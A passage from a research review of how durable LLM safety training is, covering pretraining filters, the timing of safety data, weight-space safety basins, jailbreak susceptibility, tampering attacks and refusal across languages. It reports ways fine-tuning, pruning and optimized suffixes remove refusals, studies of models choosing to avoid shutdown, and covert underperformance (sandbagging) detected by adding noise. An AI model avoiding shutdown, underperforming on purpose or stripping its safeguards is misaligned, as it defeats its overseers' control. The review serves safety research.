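O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them on 305 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier post-training safeguards had. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't improve their biology scores, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training defense that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful material.

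The researchers don't consider 10,000 steps a large obstacle, because someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain. The biology collection they used was part of a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make.

The protection also fails when someone supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with an abstract in the prompt.

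O'Brien and colleagues explain why filtering protected against biology knowledge but not against harmful compliance by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Precise facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can keep a model from learning them. Trying to comply with a harmful request is a propensity that requires only a general style of response, which a model can learn from almost any text in which someone does as asked.

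Measurements in weight space need to distinguish a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one that refuses to share it. A model that lacks the facts may have no tendency to refuse and still be unable to give a dangerous answer. Deleting weights can't restore facts that the model never learned, and random noise is extremely unlikely to. If a judge scored only useful harmful content, such a model would seem to have an enormous safety basin, even if its refusals were as fragile as any other model's. The durability that O'Brien and colleagues found is therefore evidence that the knowledge is missing, not that the tendency to refuse is stronger.

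### When to introduce safety data

If early learning makes safety durable, a model that sees safety data from the start should do best. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the same kinds of data and the same model size as Maini and colleagues. They added the rewritten text and refusals at the start of training, after 20% of the 600 billion training tokens, after 60%, or never. Each model saw only safe text until then.

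With ordinary decoding, models that began safety training 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest, both straight after pretraining and after instruction training. After mathematics fine-tuning, the model that began at 20% was the safest. Timing made no noticeable difference to how well optimized suffixes worked. With SafeBeam, starting safety training at the beginning gave the safest answers to plain requests, but starting at 20% or 60% gave much better protection against optimized suffixes.

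Sam and colleagues hypothesize that adding safety data too early may interfere with learning basic language and leave the model with shallow rules. Starting later also reduces the total amount of safety data, but safety did not rise steadily with the amount, so timing probably has some effect of its own. The error ranges for ASR appear to come from sampling each model's answers several times, so they can't show whether repeating the pretraining would rank the start times in the same order.

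Sam and colleagues also found that a simple classifier using the models' internal activity could distinguish safe from harmful text more accurately in models that had started earlier, especially when the data included labels. This property is different from separability in pruning experiments. Llama-2-7B-chat also clearly represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but Wei and colleagues could still remove its refusals.

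### Stories about AI systems

A model might also learn how to behave from text about AI in its training data. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this with models of 6.9 billion weights. The researchers generated about 11 billion tokens of stories, news articles, lectures and research papers in which an AI system faces a choice, for example between accepting shutdown and avoiding it. The AI chooses well in half of these documents and badly in the other half. The researchers added one kind or the other to a model's pretraining data, where it made up about 1% of the total.

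They then gave each pretrained model scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it picked the misaligned one. Some scenarios matched the generated documents, and others came from textbooks that the researchers had held back:

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
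| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples worked better than filtering, as Maini and colleagues also found. The difference also lasted through post-training. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model pretrained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The good examples lowered average scores on seven ability benchmarks by two to four points.

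But the examples did not have to come early. When the researchers added them only in the final 1% of pretraining, using about a tenth as much generated text, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. This is evidence against the idea that safety training has to span all of pretraining to be effective.

The effect of pretraining lasted through SFT and DPO, but this is only modest evidence of durability because neither was designed to reverse it. The models also kept most of the effect through harmless fine-tuning. In a different test, though, good examples in pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment. Choosing between two described actions also differs from refusing a harmful request, so these results can't be compared directly with an attack success rate.

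### Pretrained Qwen and Llama

All four studies test behavior, measuring answers to harmful requests or scenarios, resistance to jailbreaks, or what remains after fine-tuning. None reports how few weights the safer behavior depends on or how wide its basin is. O'Brien and colleagues leave the question of how ignorance works inside a model to future work. *Alignment Pretraining* released a set of models that differ only in their data about AI, and these would be well suited to pruning and noise experiments.

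For now, the closest evidence in weight space is an accidental comparison in the work of Orgad and colleagues. They tried to remove harmful answers from several pretrained models, testing each with prefilling. Among them were the Qwen models, which they infer had met some alignment material in pretraining. The refusal column shows the share of responses with a refusal or warning before and after pruning, with at most five points of trivia accuracy lost:

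| Pretrained model | Refusals or warnings | Harmfulness reduced, up to 5 points lost | Harmfulness reduced, up to 10 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 23% → 13% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% → 25% | 47.5% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% → 79% | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40% → 96% | 93.4% | 95.1% |

Harmful answers were easier to isolate in pretrained Qwen than in Llama. Allowing a larger loss of trivia accuracy hardly narrowed the gap. Even with a limit of 20 points, the reduction in Llama's harmful answers stayed at 57.2%. If Qwen was exposed to safety material early, this result fits poorly with the hope that early safety training ties safety to everything else a model learns, leaving no small part to cut out. The early exposure may instead have sorted the network into compartments.

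The comparison can't show that early exposure caused this, because Qwen and Llama also differ in design, size and training text. Size might explain part of the gap, since separability increased with size between the smaller Qwen chat models. Nobody outside Alibaba, which develops Qwen, knows how much safety material Qwen was trained on, or at what stage. Some of it could have been included by accident, for instance in web pages that quoted other chatbots refusing requests.

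Pruning also made both Qwen models refuse far more often, so it may have strengthened refusal without removing much of their ability to write harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues tested for this by disabling refusal in the chat models, but they did not do so in the pretrained ones. In the OLMo-3 series, a large reduction in harmful answers after SFT shrank by more than half when they disabled refusal.

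How easily a model's harmful answers can be removed doesn't show how easily its refusals can be. The limited evidence on Qwen doesn't suggest that its refusals are unusually spread out across its weights. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, as in Llama, deleting refusal weights in a narrow band of layers was enough to stop the model from refusing. Post-training could have created that band regardless of pretraining. But the pretrained model also became less safe when Qi and colleagues added noise to 1% of its weights. Unless the noise damaged the model more broadly, the refusals Qwen learned in pretraining already depended heavily on a small share of its weights.

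## Whether weight-space fragility predicts failures on new inputs

Most people who use a language model never change its weights. When its safety training fails during their use, it is usually because the input is unlike those in training. Soares's argument also concerns new situations, so weight-space measurements would bear on it more directly if they could predict which models will fail on unfamiliar requests. There is little evidence that they can, or even that they can predict how much safety a model will lose in fine-tuning, which is an easier task.

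### VISAGE as a forecast

Peng and colleagues meant VISAGE to forecast fine-tuning risk, but they reported fine-tuning results for only two of the models they scored:

| | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE | 85.32 | 73.26 |
| ASR before fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| ASR after 10 harmful examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| ASR after 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| ASR after 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

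The model with the higher score did stay slightly safer. But with only two models, a score unrelated to safety would rank them correctly half the time. With four models, that chance would be 1 in 24. Counting refusals before fine-tuning would also have ranked the two models correctly, without perturbing any weights.

The differences are also small. On 520 requests, the four-point gap after ten examples is about twice its standard error, and the gap after 100 examples is about equal to its standard error. These standard errors account only for the choice of requests. Peng and colleagues give one result for each setting, so we can't tell how much the rates would vary if they repeated the fine-tuning. Both models had also lost nearly all their safety, and a company deciding whether to allow fine-tuning would hardly care whether the resulting model complied with 85% or 89% of harmful requests.

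Bach and colleagues used VISAGE more extensively in their study of how safety drifts as a model learns successive tasks. They computed the score along 100 random directions, before and after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. Within each model, the score fell as ASR rose. But VISAGE averages safety over nearby weights, so a model that has begun to comply with harmful requests will normally score lower. The result shows that VISAGE detects damage after it has happened.

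A forecast has to use the score from before fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues didn't set out to test this, but their figures for two models allow a rough check:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE before fine-tuning | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| ASR after one task, random examples | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| ASR after one task, middling gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Average ASR over four tasks, all examples | 36.7% | 44.2% |
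| Average ASR over four tasks, random examples | 31.1% | 31.9% |
| Average ASR over four tasks, middling gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% |

Qwen had the higher starting score but was the less safe model after one task, though it was the safer one over four tasks with different training settings. The four-task averages have standard deviations of up to 23 points. Bach and colleagues also chose the range of perturbations separately for each model, so the two starting scores may not be on the same scale. The check is therefore at most weak evidence for or against VISAGE.

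Other work also uses weight-space scores as outcomes. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, from the same group, reports a VISAGE score of 21.1 for a Qwen model after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, about 30 with either of two existing defenses, and 56.1 with its own method. Springer and colleagues recommend their overlap score for assessing risk before deployment, but it also requires doing the fine-tuning first.

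### How a change of weights can imitate a change of input

Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect a link between robustness to weight changes and robustness to input changes. A language model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix W, which holds one column of numbers per token. If a user replaces token A with token B, the rest of the network receives B's column instead of A's. Overwriting A's column with B's would have the same effect without changing the prompt. The size of that weight change is the distance between the two columns.

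If a model stays safe under every weight change up to some length, it must therefore also stay safe under any token swap that corresponds to a shorter one. For k swaps, the equivalent weight change has length

d = √(Σ ‖We_i − We_i′‖²),

where We_i is the column of the original token and We_i′ that of its replacement. Chen and colleagues put this d into the same formula they used for fine-tuning to get a lower limit on average safety after the swaps.

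In practice, the limit covers few token swaps. With Chen and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-7B, the guarantee falls to one half at a distance of about 0.0038. The model represents each token with 3,584 numbers, so two tokens can differ by no more than about 0.00006 per number to stay within the limit. Chen and colleagues say that only a small fraction of swaps are close enough to have a negligible effect, such as those between certain punctuation marks or between the same word with and without a space before it.

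They call the analysis heuristic and point out that it considers only the first layer. It also assumes that the prompt breaks into tokens in roughly the same way before and after the change. Random capital letters can violate this assumption, as can any attack that greatly changes the number of tokens. The analysis therefore excludes many jailbreaks, which wrap a request in a long story or add a string of characters to it. Another limitation, which they don't discuss, is that overwriting a token's column changes every occurrence of that token in the prompt, whereas a user can change just one.

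Chen and colleagues also infer the reverse, that a model with a damaging change to its embedding weights must have a damaging change of input. This argument is even weaker. It holds if the input can be any mixture of tokens, such as 0.3 of one word and 0.7 of another, but users can send only whole tokens, and there may be no real prompt near the damaging mixture.

### Jailbreaks and particular sets of weights

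A model with a wide safety basin can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Llama-2-7B-chat keeps refusing plain requests under large random changes to its weights, but in tests by Qi, Panda and colleagues, optimized suffixes succeeded against it on 65.6% of AdvBench requests.

Peng and colleagues' jailbreak experiment complicates the link further, because slightly perturbed copies of a model often resisted prompts that had worked on the original. Much of this is probably due to how the prompts were selected. Attackers had searched for prompts that worked against one exact set of weights, so almost any change to the weights was likely to make those prompts less effective. The perturbed copies might fail on other prompts that the original resists.

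Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, avoided this by testing every model on the same public prompts. They started from models with one billion weights that other researchers had pretrained on 25 collections of text, using three random seeds for each. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared how often each prompt worked.

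| What differed between two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Order of examples in post-training | 0.984 |
| Random seed in pretraining | 0.811 |
| Seed and text in pretraining | 0.779 |

Repeating the post-training produced somewhat different weights but hardly affected which jailbreaks worked. Repeating the pretraining had a much larger effect, even with identical text. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in post-training, and in 27% of pairs that also differed in their pretraining seed. A model's weak points therefore depend on its pretraining run, and two models with the same published recipe can have different ones.

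Something in the trained weights evidently determines which prompts succeed, so measuring the weights might help predict failures. But a single number like VISAGE could at best predict how often jailbreaks work overall. That rate depended more on the text, which accounted for 49% of its variation between models. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the order of post-training examples for 19%.

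The models that Chang and colleagues released would allow a much better test than any so far, though their study didn't measure basins. Researchers could measure each basin's width on plain harmful requests and check whether it predicts the success of jailbreaks. With 75 separate pretraining runs, they would have a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.3. They would also need to show that basin width predicts more than the unmodified model's refusal rate does, because that rate is far easier to measure.

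### Tampering tests and held-out attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They asked whether the success of attacks on a model's internals predicts the success of attacks through its prompts. Most of their experiments concern unlearning, which trains a model to lose hazardous knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight checkpoints from each, and added one published model, for a total of 65 models.

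They then tried to restore the lost biology knowledge in 11 ways. Five worked through the prompt. The other six tampered with the model: two disturbed its internal activity, one pruned the 15% of weights with the lowest Wanda scores, and three fine-tuned it on either harmless text or biology papers. They measured success by how much accuracy the model regained on multiple-choice questions.

The effects of perturbing the model's activations, pruning and harmless fine-tuning all correlated with the success of the prompt attacks. The pruning result is especially relevant because this pruning doesn't target any one behavior and resembles the random changes used to measure basins. The correlations were weaker for a private UK AI Security Institute attack that most of the team could not see, but the effects of pruning and harmless fine-tuning still correlated with its success.

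Some of this agreement could come from the choice of models. An early checkpoint has lost little knowledge, so no attack can restore much, while a later one has lost more that an attack could restore. Attacks that work in unrelated ways would then tend to succeed on the same models. Che and colleagues gave more weight to the checkpoints where unlearning had worked best, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. They also warn that the 65 models are not independent of one another.

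Fine-tuning on biology papers gave a cautious upper estimate of how well prompt attacks would work. The better of two such fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and the private attack on 60. Even a reliable upper estimate can be of little help in judging which model is safer. For the best checkpoint of seven of the eight methods, the strongest tampering attack restored accuracy to 57–71%, close to the original model's 70%, while the strongest prompt attack left it at 27–39%.

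Including tampering results somewhat improved Che and colleagues' predictions of how well the worst prompt attack would work on unlearning methods left out of the fit. It raised R², the share of variation explained, by 0.05 to 0.1, but did not consistently improve predictions for the average prompt attack. Prompt attacks already predicted one another well, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering results on one set of biology questions were also poor predictors of performance on a different biology evaluation.

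The evidence on refusal is much more limited. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine versions of the same Llama model, eight meant to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. The success of tampering did not clearly correlate with the success of the five prompt attacks, although it did correlate with that of a private multi-turn attack. With nine models, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate one.

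A model's responses may be a better basis for forecasts than its weights. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) sent the same prompts to 79 models and placed models with similar responses close together on a map. A new model's position helped predict its attack success rate, even when the prompts were harmless. With 50 prompts instead of 2,622, their method picked out the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, where random guessing would score about 0.25. With that many prompts, however, most of the prediction came from counting how many of the 50 attacks had worked. The map helped most with five prompts or fewer. The method needs only a model's responses, so it can also cover commercial models whose weights are private.

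### Flat minima and unfamiliar data

Machine-learning researchers have debated a more general version of this question for decades. A model's sharpness is how much its loss rises when its weights change by a given amount, so a model with low sharpness lies in a wide, flat region of the loss surface. Many researchers have expected flat models to do better on new data, reasoning that a change in the data shifts the loss surface slightly and that the loss of a model in a flat region would change little as a result.

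In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) found little evidence that flatter modern networks do better on new inputs. They scaled each weight change to the size of the weight, because rescaling a network can otherwise change its apparent flatness. One test compared 72 versions of CLIP, a model that links images to text, most of them fine-tuned to classify photographs. The flatter versions did worse on unfamiliar material such as sketches. High learning rates had made them flatter but also changed more of the broadly useful features that CLIP learned in pretraining.

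Their language test, which is closer to the question about refusal, used 50 copies of BERT, an older language model, that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. All 50 did about equally well on familiar sentences, but on sentences designed to expose shortcuts, their error rates in one category ranged from 45% to 95%. Sharpness did not predict which copies would do badly, since its correlation with error never exceeded 0.04.

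A toy model in the same paper helps explain why. With suitable scaling, its sharpness under random weight changes equals the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients that determine its predictions, and its sharpness in the worst direction equals the largest absolute value. A small sum suits data in which only a few input features matter, while a small maximum suits data in which many do. The best measure of flatness therefore depends on the data, which makes it hard to choose a single measure for unseen inputs.

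Theory still gives flatness some role. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) derives a sharpness-dependent upper limit on a model's error on unfamiliar data. A correct limit can still rank models badly, because their actual errors may lie far below it. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that another quantity from bounds of this kind usually correlates with performance in the wrong direction.

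These experiments measured classification accuracy in models much smaller than current chat models, so they can't rule out a link between safety basins and refusal, but they show that such a link needs direct evidence.

### New languages

Experiments across languages show that particular neurons affect whether models refuse unfamiliar inputs. Safety training relies heavily on English and a few other well-documented languages, and models refuse less reliably in other languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identifies neurons that affect refusal in each language, then selects those that well-documented and less-documented languages share. Suppressing the shared neurons made models less safe in many less-documented languages at once, and strengthening them made refusal more consistent across languages.

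*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) describes a shared set of this kind as less than 0.3% of all neurons, but finds that the amount of sharing varies between models. In some models, the features for safety and language are closely entangled, and editing safety-relevant weights also affects which language the model uses. Sharing is greatest in the middle layers, but the safety signals are strongest elsewhere.

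Refusal in a new language can thus depend on some of the same few units as refusal in English. To use this to forecast failures, researchers would have to measure how concentrated or fragile refusal is in English across many models, then check whether the most fragile ones fail most often in, say, Swahili. Che and colleagues tried translated requests and long prompts full of examples, but dropped both because they consistently failed to restore the lost knowledge. Their correlations therefore don't cover these two kinds of input. They also don't cover models that work as agents.

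### Failures other than compliance

Nearly all these measures concern whether a model refuses harmful requests. An exception is Orgad and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment, which found that deleting a few weights before fine-tuning kept bad behavior from spreading to unrelated subjects. But they chose those weights using answers from a model that had already learned the bad behavior, so no one could have used their method to predict it.

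Refusal tests don't measure covert underperformance, in which a model does worse work than it could and doesn't disclose it, perhaps only when a task has a certain purpose.

VISAGE and the usual safety basins count answers to harmful requests, so they would miss a model that refuses every such request, even with heavy noise added to its weights, but does poor work on a harmless task. Chen and colleagues' definition of a basin works for any score between 0 and 1, so researchers could describe a task's purpose to a model in two different ways and apply the definition to the gap between its scores. For commercial models whose weights are private, the developer would have to run the test or grant access.

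Random noise might be more useful for detecting that a model is holding back than for predicting it. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but if the model is holding back, noise may disrupt that behavior before it damages the underlying skill, and the score may rise. Researchers have seen scores rise this way in open models they had instructed to underperform. Those results don't establish whether the method works on a model that learned to underperform during training. A rise in the score would also reveal the problem only once the model already had it.
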